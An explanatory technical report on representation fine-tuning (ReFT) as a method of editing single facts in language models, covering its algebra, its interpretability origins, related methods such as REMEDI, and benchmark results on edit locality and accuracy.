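# Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) for editing facts in language models

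## What it means to edit a fact in a language model

Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) changes how a language model behaves without changing its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. It instead trains a small added function that alters the vectors the model computes as it turns a prompt into an answer. *ReFT* (2024) introduced the method as an efficient way to adapt models to new tasks. Researchers have since tried it on the narrower task of knowledge editing, which means making a model give a new answer to one factual question while leaving its other answers unchanged.

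Models need such edits because their training data stop at some date. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights that appears in many editing experiments, has a cut-off of March 2023, according to *Profiling and optimization of multi-card GPU machine learning jobs* (2025). It will most likely complete the prompt "The president of the United States is" with "Joe Biden". An edit should change that answer to "Donald Trump" without retraining the whole model.

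### From a prompt to the next word

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions: a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and, in the 8B version, 32 layers and a list of 4,096 numbers for each token in the prompt. That list is the token's hidden state. It starts as a fixed entry looked up for the token, and each layer then revises it in two steps. The attention step computes from the hidden states at this position and at earlier ones, so it carries information along the prompt. The feed-forward step works on each position separately. Neither step replaces the hidden state. Each adds its output to what is already there, which Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write as

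$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $\ell$ is the number of the layer. The hidden state after layer 20 is therefore the starting vector plus forty additions. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A vector that somebody adds to the sum at layer 15 becomes part of the input to every later layer, and ReFT depends on exactly that.

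After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary entry. This gives 128,000 scores, which a function called softmax turns into probabilities that add up to one. The model uses only the final position to predict the next token. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, the final position is the only one with access to the entire prompt. In the running example, that position holds the word "is". The model produces one token there, perhaps "Joe", appends it to the prompt and runs again to get the surname.

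An answer starts to form well before the last layer. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, applied the unembedding matrix to intermediate hidden states of an older model, GPT2-XL, on the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". "Cape", probably the start of Cape Town, entered the top ten candidates at layer 39, and three layers later "South" ranked first. This readout is crude because intermediate hidden states do not line up well with a matrix meant for the final one. Lombardo and colleagues trained a separate correction for each layer in eight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. The leading candidate already matched the model's final token at 20% of positions near the first layer, and at 35% about a fifth of the way through the layers. Someone who wants to change an answer inside the model can therefore choose the layer at which to do it.

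### The request, and four ways to judge the result

Researchers who study editing break a fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Rome, is located in, Italy) or (United States, has as president, Joe Biden). An edit keeps the subject and relation and changes the object. The edit request is plain text, with a prompt that expresses the subject and relation, plus the new answer. The new answer doesn't have to be true. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of changing Barack Obama's birthplace from Hawaii to Kenya. False answers are useful in experiments because the unedited model is unlikely to produce them.

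Researchers add further questions to each edit request to check how the edit affects other prompts. One entry in QAEdit, a test set that Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built for *The Mirage of Model Editing*, has the prompt "To whom was Grete Stern married?" with the answer Horacio Coppola. The entry also includes a rephrasing, "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?", and an unrelated question about the year London's clock tower went up.

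The US presidency is a fuller example. *Unlocking Efficient, Scalable, and Continual Knowledge Editing with Basis-Level Representation Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it with Joe Biden as the new answer, and the table gives an updated version. The second column lists the answers one would expect from a model whose training data end in March 2023.

| Prompt | Before the edit | Wanted after the edit | Criterion |
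|---|---|---|---|
| The president of the United States is | Joe Biden | Donald Trump | reliability |
| The person now serving as US president is | Joe Biden | Donald Trump | generality |
| The first lady of the United States is | Jill Biden | Melania Trump | portability |
| The prime minister of the United Kingdom is | Rishi Sunak | Rishi Sunak | locality |

Reliability is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generality is how often it gives that answer to rephrasings of the prompt. A method can score well on reliability but badly on generality if it ties the new answer to the prompt's exact wording.

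Portability is how often the model correctly answers questions whose answers follow from the new fact. This requires more than recognizing a rephrasing. To get from the new president to Melania Trump, whom The White House's *First Lady Melania Trump Honors the Spirit of Blair House* (2026) confirms as first lady, the model has to combine the edit with a marriage already in its training data. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) includes the question of which country the music genre played by Hamid Drake comes from, which requires one step from the musician to the genre and another from the genre to the country. The same test item uses the question of what genre Drake plays as a locality test, so that answer must stay the same while the country changes.

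Locality measures how often answers to unrelated prompts stay the same after an edit, whether or not those answers are right. Suppose the model named Rishi Sunak as British prime minister before the presidency edit. To preserve locality, it must still name him afterwards, although he is two prime ministers out of date. Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer on 20 July 2026, as ABC7 reported in *Andy Burnham becomes UK's next prime minister* (2026). If the edit changed the model's answer from Sunak to Burnham, that would count as a side effect, even though the new answer is correct. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) define locality this way in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, comparing the model's behaviour on a query before and after the edit without an outside answer key.

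The boundary between portability and locality can be hard to draw. For example, the edit "Donald Trump is president" does not mention the vice-president, so it may seem that the old answer, Kamala Harris, should stay, but Trump and Harris never held office together. Whoever writes the test questions has to decide whether the answer should change. An edit's scope is the set of prompts on which it actually changes the model's behaviour, and it should include the first three rows of the table but not the fourth.

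Terms vary between papers. Many authors write "generalization" instead of "generality". Liu, Xu and colleagues use "specificity" and "edit locality" as synonyms, but Benz and colleagues use "specificity" to mean that other facts are preserved and "locality" to mean that an edit changes only a few parameters.

### Why fine-tuning spills over

The obvious way to install a new answer is to fine-tune the model, which means continuing to train it on that answer. An algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the weights that make "Donald Trump" more probable after the prompt. But the model uses the same weights for every other prompt, so these changes can also alter other answers, such as the one about the British prime minister. Because the training covers only the one prompt, it doesn't detect such side effects unless someone adds examples of what should stay the same.

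Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) show in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* that teaching a model one new association can change its answers to other questions. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, generate 1,320 short texts, many of them bizarre, each built around one of twelve keywords. They then trained models on one text at a time, inserting it into 20 to 40 consecutive training batches. After training on a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, the model also gave vermilion as a colour for polluted water, sand and human skin, in place of answers it had previously given with high certainty. The spillover was much weaker on prompts about other themes, such as countries or jobs. It was marked when the model had given the keyword a probability below roughly one in a thousand in that context, and slight above that. This is a problem for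 editing, because an edit usually aims at an answer to which the model assigns a low probability.

But some of fine-tuning's poor reputation comes from how editing researchers ran it. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined existing code and found that it trained on one fact until the model reproduced it, then moved to the next and never went back. They trained Llama 3 8B this way on 1,000 facts in five groups. At the end, the model gave the new answer for 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first, because later edits had overwritten earlier ones. When they shuffled all 1,000 facts and trained on them in several passes, as ordinary training does, every group reached at least 97%.

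General ability was harder to preserve. The unedited model averaged 57% on five standard benchmarks. The average fell to 28% with the one-at-a-time procedure and to 39% with repeated passes. It returned to 57%, even after 3,000 edits, when the researchers averaged each update over several facts and trained only one matrix in layer 22. The damage therefore depends heavily on which weights change and how. But these benchmarks cover skills such as arithmetic and translation, so a model could keep the same average and still give wrong answers about neighbouring facts.

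### Two places to make the change

An edit can change a model's weights or its hidden states. Fine-tuning changes the weights, as do ROME and MEMIT, two well-known methods that calculate a targeted change to selected matrices. Liu, Li and colleagues suspect that a weakness of all such methods is that the altered weights are used to process every input, even inputs unrelated to the edited fact.

ReFT leaves the weights frozen. While the model runs, a learned function overwrites the hidden state at chosen layers and token positions, and later layers compute from the altered vector. Removing the function restores the original model exactly. The overwriting is also more selective than a weight change, because the function leaves hidden states at other positions in that layer unchanged.

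However, restricting an edit to certain positions does not restrict it to one fact. A rule such as "the last token of the prompt" selects a position in the question about the British prime minister as well as in the one about the president. How the edit affects the answer about the prime minister depends on what the function does to the vector at that position, which takes a little geometry to explain.

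### Subspaces and projections, in a room

If a hidden state had three numbers instead of 4,096, it would mark a point in a room, or equally an arrow to that point from one corner of the floor. The state (2, 1, 3) would be two metres east of the corner, one north and three up. A subspace is a flat region that passes through the corner and extends without limit. The floor, extended this way, is a subspace, and so is any straight line or tilted plane through the corner. The floor has two independent directions and a line has one. In ReFT, this count is the rank, $r$.

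Projecting the point onto the floor drops it straight down to (2, 1, 0). Multiplying the matrix $R$, whose rows are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), by the hidden state $h$ gives the two floor coordinates, (2, 1). The transposed matrix $R^T$ does the reverse, turning two floor coordinates into an arrow that lies flat on the floor.

Suppose an edit should move the floor coordinates to (5, 4). It subtracts the old coordinates from the new ones to get (3, 3), uses $R^T$ to convert this difference into the arrow (3, 3, 0), and adds the arrow to the hidden state. The point lands at (5, 4, 3). Its height stays the same, as it would for any choice of floor coordinates. The drawing in *ReFT* shows this case, a rank-2 edit of a three-number hidden state. LoReFT, the main form of the method, computes the new coordinates from the hidden state.

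The rows of $R$ in this example are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and they are at right angles to each other, so $RR^T$ is the identity matrix. Both conditions matter for hitting the target. If the first row were (2, 0, 0) instead, the measured coordinate for two metres east would be 4. To raise it to 10, the edit would add the difference, 6, times (2, 0, 0). This would move the point twelve metres east, and the measurement would become 28. If the rows were not at right angles, a correction along one would also change the measurement along the other.

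The floor is a slightly simplified example because it lines up with the coordinate axes, whereas a learned subspace will normally be tilted. Suppose the subspace is defined by the single row (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length one and points partly east and partly up. The original point (2, 1, 3) has a coordinate of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6 along this row. Raising that coordinate to 5 means adding 1.4 × (0.6, 0, 0.8), which moves the point to (2.84, 1, 4.12). This rank-one edit changes two of the three numbers. In Llama 3 8B, an edit of rank 12, a size that Liu, Li and colleagues used, can change all 4,096 numbers in a hidden state, but it moves the vector along only 12 directions and leaves it unchanged in the 4,084 directions perpendicular to them.

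## The ReFT intervention and where it came from

Interpretability researchers overwrite a model's hidden states to find out what information those states carry. *ReFT* took the formula for one such experiment and changed where the new values come from.

### Swapping hidden states between prompts

The basic experiment is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the model on a source input and saves one of its hidden states. They then run the model on a base input, replace the corresponding hidden state with the saved one, and let the later layers compute from it.

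Suppose the base prompt is "The president of the United States is" and the source prompt is "The husband of Melania Trump is". If the model answers the source prompt correctly, replacing the base's last-position hidden state with the source's after the final layer must change the output from "Joe" to "Donald", because the model predicts the next token from that vector alone. The same swap after layer 15 is more informative because the later layers also attend to the base prompt's earlier tokens. If the model still outputs "Donald", the swapped state carried enough information to determine the answer.

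Swapping the whole state doesn't show which part of it mattered. Swapping only a few of its 4,096 numbers may not isolate that part either, because a piece of information may be spread across many of them. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden numbers are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each mixes both inputs. The network adds the hidden numbers, subtracts 1.8 and outputs "true" if the result is positive.

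The base (0, 1) gives hidden numbers of about (−0.34, 0.94) and a score of −1.2, so the output is "false". The source (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28) and a score of 0.08, so the output is "true". Copying the first hidden number from source to base gives (0.60, 0.94) and a score of −0.26. The output stays "false", though it should become "true" if that number held the first input. Undoing the rotation before the swap fixes this, because the network keeps its two inputs separate along tilted directions. The base coordinates are then (0, 1) again, the swap turns them into (1, 1), and rotating back gives the score of 0.08, so the output is "true".

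### Swapping only a subspace

A distributed interchange intervention does the same thing in a larger model. Let $h$ be the base hidden state, $s$ the source hidden state, and $R$ a matrix whose $r$ orthonormal rows define a subspace. The part of $h$ inside the subspace is $R^TRh$, and the rest is $h - R^TRh$. Keeping the rest and taking the subspace part from the source gives

$$(h - R^TRh) + R^TRs = h + R^T(Rs - Rh)$$

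*ReFT* writes the base state as $b$, so its formula is $b + R^T(Rs - Rb)$. This report uses $h$ instead because $b$ denotes another term below.

Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, learns $R$ by gradient descent while the model stays frozen. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about what the subspace encodes, which predicts the output a swap should produce for each pair of base and source. The search adjusts $R$ so that swaps produce those outputs as often as possible. The researcher has to choose the subspace's number of dimensions by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced this choice with a learned mask and applied the method to Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions.

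Geiger and colleagues tried the search on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and judges whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. They hypothesized that the network first computes whether the objects in each pair are equal. With a learned subspace, up to 100% of swaps had the predicted effect, compared with at most 60% for a brute-force search over groups of individual neurons.

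But a high score isn't enough to establish what a subspace represents. In a second experiment, on the language model BERT, the search found a subspace that seemed to encode whether one word entails another, again with a score of 100%. This subspace split almost perfectly into two smaller ones, each encoding the identity of one word. The researchers also ran the search on untrained networks with random weights, which performed at chance. The search achieved nothing when the hidden layer was small, but the score rose when they made the layer orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. Apparently, a large enough space contains some direction that changes the output, even if training has stored nothing there.

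The same caution applies to ReFT, which also finds its subspace by gradient descent. A successful edit shows that changing the hidden state in that subspace makes the model output "Donald Trump", but it is much weaker evidence that the model stores its knowledge of presidents there.

### Replacing the source with a learned target

LoReFT removes the source prompt. Where the distributed swap uses the source's coordinates $Rs$, LoReFT computes new coordinates from the hidden state it is about to change:

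$$\Phi(h) = h + R^T(Ah + b - Rh)$$

As in the room example, $Rh$ gives the current coordinates, and $R^T$ turns the required change in coordinates into a vector, which the function adds to $h$. The new part is the formula for the target coordinates, $Ah + b$, where $A$ is a matrix with $r$ rows and $d$ columns, $d$ is the length of the hidden state, and $b$ is a list of $r$ numbers.

(*ReFT* writes $W$ for $A$.) Training adjusts $R$, $A$ and $b$ to make the wanted answer more probable. It needs no hypothesis about how the model works, and no prompt that already leads to the new answer. This suits fact editing, where the model might never give the new answer on its own, such as Kenya for Obama's birthplace. But nothing ties the target coordinates to values that a real prompt would produce, so later layers may receive vectors unlike any from the model's original training.

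The function has only $2rd + r$ trainable parameters. For a hidden state of length 4,096, that is 8,193 parameters at rank 1 and 98,316 at rank 12.

A rank-one case with three-number hidden states can be worked by hand. Let

$$R = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0), \quad A = (0.1,\ 0,\ 0.3), \quad b = 3, \quad h = (1,\ 2,\ 3)$$

1. The current coordinate is $Rh = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 2 = 2.2$.
2. The target coordinate is $Ah + b = 0.1 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 3 + 3 = 4.0$.
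3. The difference is 1.8, and $R^T$ turns it into $1.8 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.08, 1.44, 0)$.
4. The new hidden state is $(1, 2, 3) + (1.08, 1.44, 0) = (2.08, 3.44, 3)$.

Measuring the new state along $R$ gives $0.6 \times 2.08 + 0.8 \times 3.44 = 4.0$, as intended.

The same function can be applied to (1, 2, 8), which differs only in the third number. $R$ has a zero there, so the current coordinate is still 2.2, but the target is now $0.1 + 2.4 + 3 = 5.5$, and the new state is (2.98, 4.64, 8). The edit can't change the third number, but that number affects how far the edit moves the other two. In a language model, one trained function could therefore move the hidden state a long way on the question about the president and hardly at all on the one about the prime minister, depending on the values of $A$ after training.

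Some settings of $A$ and $b$ give simpler methods. If $A = R$ and $b = 0$, the target equals the current coordinates, so the hidden state doesn't change. If $A = R$ and $b$ is not zero, the function adds the same vector, $R^Tb$, to every hidden state, which is called a steering vector. If $A = 0$, every hidden state ends up with the same coordinates $b$ in the subspace, whatever the prompt.

### Function, positions and layer

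The formula alone doesn't determine where the edit happens. *ReFT* therefore defines an intervention as a triple $\langle \Phi, P, l \rangle$: a function $\Phi$, a set of token positions $P$ and a layer $l$. As soon as layer $l$ has computed its hidden states, the intervention overwrites some of them:

$$h_p^{(l)} \leftarrow \begin{cases} \Phi(h_p^{(l)}) & \text{if } p \in P \\ h_p^{(l)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

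A ReFT method is a set of these interventions, each with its own parameters. Two interventions in the same layer cannot act on the same position, so their order does not matter. In the 2024 experiments, $P$ contained the first few and last few tokens of the prompt, so the number of edited positions did not grow with the prompt's length.

Those interventions acted only on the prompt. After the model produces "Donald", it predicts "Trump" from a new position whose hidden state the interventions don't edit. That position attends to the edited positions in every layer after $l$, so the edit still affects the second token. *What is representation finetuning?* (2024), a web page introducing the method, calls it unexpected that editing prompt tokens gave control over long outputs.

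LoReFT's developers also tested how much text a single edit could hold. They removed the $Ah$ term, set the rank to 1 and trained the intervention on one example, a fixed prompt followed by the opening of *Alice in Wonderland*. LLaMA-7B, a Meta model from 2023, then reproduced up to 2,048 tokens of the book, and this worked at almost every layer. A two-token answer should therefore fit easily into one dimension. The test used only one prompt, so it couldn't measure how the same edit would affect other prompts. The developers wrote that they were "not sure yet" why LoReFT works.

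### The simpler variant, DiReFT

*ReFT* also introduced DiReFT, which drops the orthonormal constraint and the subtraction:

$$\Phi(h) = h + B^T(Ah + b)$$

$A$ and $B$ are both unconstrained matrices with $r$ rows and $d$ columns. The bracket now contains the amount of each row of $B$ to add, instead of target coordinates. Any LoReFT function fits this form, with $B = R$ and $A - R$ in place of $A$. In the worked example, $A - R$ is (−0.5, −0.8, 0.3), and the bracket comes to $-0.5 - 1.6 + 0.9 + 3 = 1.8$, the same change as before. DiReFT takes less compute to train because it doesn't have to keep the rows orthonormal at every step.

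DiReFT closely resembles LoRA, a popular method for fine-tuning a model by training few parameters. LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and changes its output from $Wx$ to $Wx + BAx$, where $A$ and $B$ are small trained matrices and $B$ has $r$ columns. DiReFT applies much the same operation directly to the hidden state at chosen token positions, whereas LoRA normally applies it at every position.

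### REMEDI, an earlier editor of hidden states

A year before ReFT, Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, had already edited facts by changing hidden states. Their method, REMEDI, takes the new fact as text. To make a model treat the mathematician Leonhard Euler as an opera composer, it first runs the model on a statement of that fact and averages the hidden states of the words that express the new attribute. It then changes the hidden state of the last token of Euler's name, in one layer:

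$$h_{\text{entity}} \leftarrow h_{\text{entity}} + M h_{\text{attribute}} + c$$

The matrix $M$ and vector $c$ convert the model's encoding of a statement into an addition that changes what the model generates about the entity. Hernandez and colleagues trained them to make the new answer more probable, make the old one less probable, and keep the predictions between the name and the answer roughly unchanged. Without the third goal, the model could learn to predict the new answer everywhere.

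They tested REMEDI on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. The edits came from CounterFact, a set of deliberately false changes to facts, such as changing Megan Rapinoe's sport from soccer to tennis. They trained $M$ and $c$ on 5,000 of these edits and tested on 5,000 others, applying each edit in layer 1.

| Method | Efficacy | Neighborhood | Essence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fact placed in the prompt | 80.2 | 100.0 | 40.5 |
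| REMEDI | 98.2 | 100.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 10.6 | 28.6 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 79.1 | 27.0 |

Efficacy is the percentage of edits after which the model finds the new answer more probable than the old one on a rephrased prompt. This is easier than generating the new answer, since a third answer could still rank first. The neighborhood score measures how often facts about similar entities remain unchanged. Essence compares what the model writes about the entity before and after the edit, with higher scores meaning more similar text.

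REMEDI's efficacy is impressive because the editor had never seen the test facts, yet it scored higher than stating them in the prompt. Its perfect neighborhood score is less impressive. REMEDI edits only the entity that the user selects, so a prompt about a different entity runs through an unmodified model. Stating the fact in the prompt also scored 100, presumably for the same reason. ROME and fine-tuning don't rely on the user to select an entity, so the comparison favors REMEDI by assuming that its user already knows which prompts the edit concerns.

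The low essence score means that edits changed more than the requested fact. After the opera edit, GPT-J described Euler as born in Venice and trained in Rome. That may be a reasonable guess about an opera composer, but the requested edit did not include a new birthplace. Putting the opera fact in the prompt instead changed too little, and GPT-J still described Euler as a mathematician.

In another experiment, Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J a sentence from a person's biography and had it rank 28 occupations. The model ranked the correct one first in 55% of cases. When REMEDI also added a vector encoding the same sentence to the model's representation of the person's name, accuracy rose to 71%. With the vector but no biography in the prompt, accuracy was 66%, compared with 5% for the name alone, so the vector could largely replace the text.

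ReFT differs from REMEDI mainly in what it learns. REMEDI trains one general editor on thousands of facts, after which a new edit needs only a sentence. Each ReFT edit needs its own training because $R$, $A$ and $b$ contain the new answer. REMEDI's addition depends on the new fact but not on the entity's hidden state, whereas LoReFT computes its change from that hidden state. Because $M$ is a full matrix, REMEDI can change the hidden state in any direction, while LoReFT can change it only within $r$ dimensions.

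### How ReFT performed on other tasks

REMEDI was tested on facts, but ReFT was developed to fine-tune models for whole tasks. The benchmark results below indicate how well the function learns in general, and none of them involves fact editing.

In 2024, *ReFT* compared LoReFT with LoRA on LLaMA-7B. LoReFT did better on eight sets of commonsense questions, averaging 80.2% to LoRA's 74.7%, but worse on four sets of arithmetic problems, averaging 42.6% to LoRA's 46.9%. It trained parameters equal to 0.031% of the model's size, compared with 0.826% for LoRA. DiReFT scored slightly below LoReFT on both, at 79.0% and 40.6%. The model only had to choose a short answer on the commonsense tasks, but had to write out its reasoning on the arithmetic ones. The developers suspected that the effect of editing the prompt's representations fades as the output gets longer.

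LoReFT also did well in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tested ways to make a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its replies. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 on concept, relevance and fluency combined. Averaged over two layers each of Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, LoReFT scored 0.741 and LoRA 0.615, but asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. Prompting and LoReFT were level on the smaller model, while on the larger one prompting scored about 1.07 and LoReFT about 0.77.

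A simpler intervention later beat LoReFT on this benchmark. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single steering vector and its strength together and added the vector only at a few prompt tokens, an idea they took from ReFT. On one layer of each Gemma model, their best version scored 0.803 and 0.905, compared with 0.701 and 0.777 for LoReFT, scores they copied from Wu and colleagues. Part of the gain came from a training objective that also used examples of unwanted replies. With the ordinary objective, the vector still beat LoReFT, scoring 0.758 and 0.859. A target that depends on the hidden state was therefore not essential for this task. Such a target matters more for a fact edit, which should affect some prompts and spare others.

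Bao and colleagues also found that steering reduced maths accuracy as a side effect, though less so when they edited only a few positions. Gemma-2-9B solved 93% of a small set of school maths problems without steering and 67 to 68% with the prompt-only vector. When they steered every token, including the generated ones, accuracy fell below 9%.

The most direct follow-up is *PreFT* (Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes several of ReFT's developers. They found DiReFT the most effective form, reversing the 2024 ranking. They also found that the original code initialized LoReFT incorrectly. An untrained LoReFT function should leave hidden states unchanged, but $R$ and $A$ started from unrelated random values, so the function changed hidden states before any training. Starting with $A = R$ and $b = 0$ fixes this. With the old starting values, a higher rank did not reliably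 improve LoReFT, and the team thinks the initialization probably caused this. Studies that used the original code may therefore understate what LoReFT can do.

The new experiments also make the arithmetic weakness look less fundamental. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B on school maths problems, intervening in every layer. With DiReFT acting on all tokens, including generated ones, the model solved 66.9% of the problems, compared with 67.0% for a LoRA of similar size. Restricting both methods to the prompt lowered the scores to 60.1% for DiReFT and 58.8% for LoRA. The results were noisy, and at one other rank LoRA did better with the restriction. Across all the reinforcement-learning tests, acting only on the prompt lowered scores by about two points on average.

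DiReFT had a clearer problem with long outputs. The team trained models to write texts of a requested length, from a few hundred words to many thousands. When DiReFT acted only on the prompt, the model wrote too much, and on most requests for 2,000 tokens or more it kept writing until it hit the 32,000-token limit. LoRA under the same restriction followed the requested lengths about as well as when it acted on every token. Stating an edited fact usually takes only a few tokens, so this failure should matter less for fact editing.

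## What the orthonormal projection confines, and what it does not

LoReFT requires the rows of $R$ to be orthonormal, while DiReFT leaves its matrices unconstrained and trains faster. The guarantees that the orthonormality constraint gives for one hidden state in one layer can be derived exactly in a few lines of algebra, but they don't cover which prompts an edit affects or what later layers do with the edited state.

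### Where the change points and where it lands

Let $c$ stand for the bracket in the LoReFT formula:

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^Tc, \qquad c = Ah + b - Rh$$

The product $R^Tc$ is a weighted sum of the rows of $R$, with the $r$ numbers in $c$ as the weights. The change therefore always lies in the subspace that those rows span. Now take any direction $u$ at right angles to all the rows, so that $Ru = 0$. The component of the new state along $u$ is

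$$u^T\Phi(h) = u^Th + (Ru)^Tc = u^Th$$

This is the same as before the edit. Nothing perpendicular to the subspace changes, whatever values training gives to $A$ and $b$.

This argument doesn't use the lengths of the rows or the angles between them, so it holds for any $R$. DiReFT confines its change just as strictly, to the span of the rows of $B$. Orthonormality matters for where in the subspace the state ends up. Measuring the new state with $R$ gives

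$$R\Phi(h) = Rh + RR^T(Ah + b - Rh)$$

If $RR^T$ is the identity matrix, the two $Rh$ terms cancel and leave $Ah + b$, so the edited state has exactly the target coordinates.

The worked example from the previous section shows what goes wrong when $R$ is not orthonormal. With $R = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, $A = (0.1, 0, 0.3)$, $b = 3$ and $h = (1, 2, 3)$, the edit moved the coordinate from 2.2 to its target of 4.0. Doubling $R$ to $(1.2, 1.6, 0)$ keeps its direction but makes $RR^T$ equal to 4 instead of 1.

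1. The current coordinate is now $1.2 \times 1 + 1.6 \times 2 = 4.4$.
2. The target is still 4.0, so $c = -0.4$.
3. The new state is $(1, 2, 3) - 0.4 \times (1.2, 1.6, 0) = (0.52, 1.36, 3)$.
4. Its coordinate is $1.2 \times 0.52 + 1.6 \times 1.36 = 2.8$.

The coordinate should have dropped by 0.4 but dropped by 1.6, four times the intended amount. The third number is still 3 because the change remains confined to the direction of $R$.

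### Keeping the rows orthonormal during training

Ordinary gradient descent would soon break the orthonormality constraint on $R$. One step might turn the row (0.6, 0.8, 0) into (0.6, 0.9, 0), which has length 1.08 instead of 1. Software could repair $R$ after every step by removing from each row the part that points along earlier rows, then dividing the row by its length.

The library released with *ReFT* keeps $R$ orthonormal during training without having to repair it. It uses a feature of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning toolkit, that stores an unconstrained matrix and computes an orthonormal $R$ from it whenever $R$ is needed. Gradient descent adjusts only the stored matrix. For a matrix of this shape, PyTorch by default builds $R$ from a series of reflections. Reflections preserve lengths and angles, so applying them to $r$ coordinate axes, which are already orthonormal, always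 gives $r$ orthonormal rows.

The computation needed to keep the rows of $R$ orthonormal depends on how many rows there are. Distributed alignment search, the interpretability method behind LoReFT, originally learned a complete rotation of the hidden state, and *Interpretability at Scale* also trained a full orthogonal matrix. For a state of 4,096 numbers, that matrix has almost 17 million entries. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) learned only the rows it needed. With 128 rows, training on 1,000 examples took about 50 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with about 35 seconds for a method that selected individual numbers in the hidden state and so needed no orthogonal rows. An edit of rank 12 has less than a tenth as many rows, so the overhead should be smaller. After training, the software can store the finished $R$, so the constraint adds no computation when the model runs.

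### What the constraint did for accuracy

The doubled row missed its target, but an orthonormal row could have produced the same result. If $R$ stays at $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and we set $A = (-1.6, -2.4, 0.6)$ and $b = 6$, the target for (1, 2, 3) is 1.4, and the edit moves the state to (0.52, 1.36, 3), as the doubled row did. The two functions also give the same output for every other hidden state.

This works in general. Let $S$ be any matrix with $r$ independent rows. Those rows span the same subspace as some orthonormal $R$, so $S = LR$ for an invertible $r$-by-$r$ matrix $L$. Then

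$$h + S^T(Ah + b - Sh) = h + R^T(A'h + b' - Rh)$$

with $A' = L^TA - L^TLR + R$ and $b' = L^Tb$. The constraint therefore doesn't change which edits are possible. It changes how training searches for them, and it makes $Ah + b$ directly readable as the coordinates after the edit.

One would therefore expect little effect on accuracy, and the 2024 experiments found little. *ReFT* trained several versions of the function on arithmetic problems and reported the average accuracy on four test sets over three training runs:

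| Function | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| LoReFT: $h + R^T(Ah + b - Rh)$ | 42.6 | 49.6 |
| Same formula, rows not orthonormal | 42.4 | 49.0 |
| No subtraction: $h + R^T(Ah + b)$ | 42.9 | 49.3 |
| Fixed target: $h + R^T(b - Rh)$ | 37.1 | 47.4 |
| Fixed vector: $h + R^Tb$ | 31.3 | 39.5 |

The 0.2-point gap on the smaller model is well within the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about half a point for LoReFT and 0.7 without the constraint. The non-orthonormal version also used less memory. Removing $A$ did much more damage, lowering accuracy on LLaMA-7B by 5.5 points with a fixed target and by 11.3 with a fixed vector.

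These runs predate the 2026 correction to LoReFT's starting values, and they tested arithmetic rather than fact editing. They are still good evidence that accuracy is not a reason to keep the constraint.

### Which inputs the edit moves

$R$ limits the directions in which a hidden state can move, but not which hidden states move. Suppose (1, 2, 3) is the state for the question about the US president, and the original edit moves it by 1.8. An unrelated prompt produces the state (−2, 1, 0.5). Its current coordinate is $0.6 \times (-2) + 0.8 \times 1 = -0.4$, and its target is $0.1 \times (-2) + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 3 = 2.95$. The edit moves it by 3.35, to (0.01, 3.68, 0.5).

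The unrelated state moves almost twice as far as the state the edit was meant to change. The algebra still holds, since the change lies along $R$, the third number stays at 0.5, and the new coordinate is exactly 2.95. But this does not protect the unrelated answer, and the theorem on disturbed facts, discussed later, makes that problem precise. The word "projection" can mislead here, because AlphaEdit, which edits weights, uses a projection to limit which inputs its change affects.

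### What later layers do with a confined change

The change also stays confined only until the next layer processes it. Llama models rescale the hidden state before each attention and feed-forward step, dividing it by the root mean square of its numbers. For (1, 2, 3), that is about 2.16, so the third number enters the next step as 1.39. After the original edit, the state is (2.08, 3.44, 3) and its root mean square is about 2.90. The third number is still 3, but it now enters the next step as 1.04. (A real model also multiplies each number by a learned factor, which makes no difference to the argument.)

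The attention and feed-forward steps then compute from these altered inputs and can add their output in any direction, so one layer after the edit, the hidden state may differ from the unedited one in all 4,096 dimensions.

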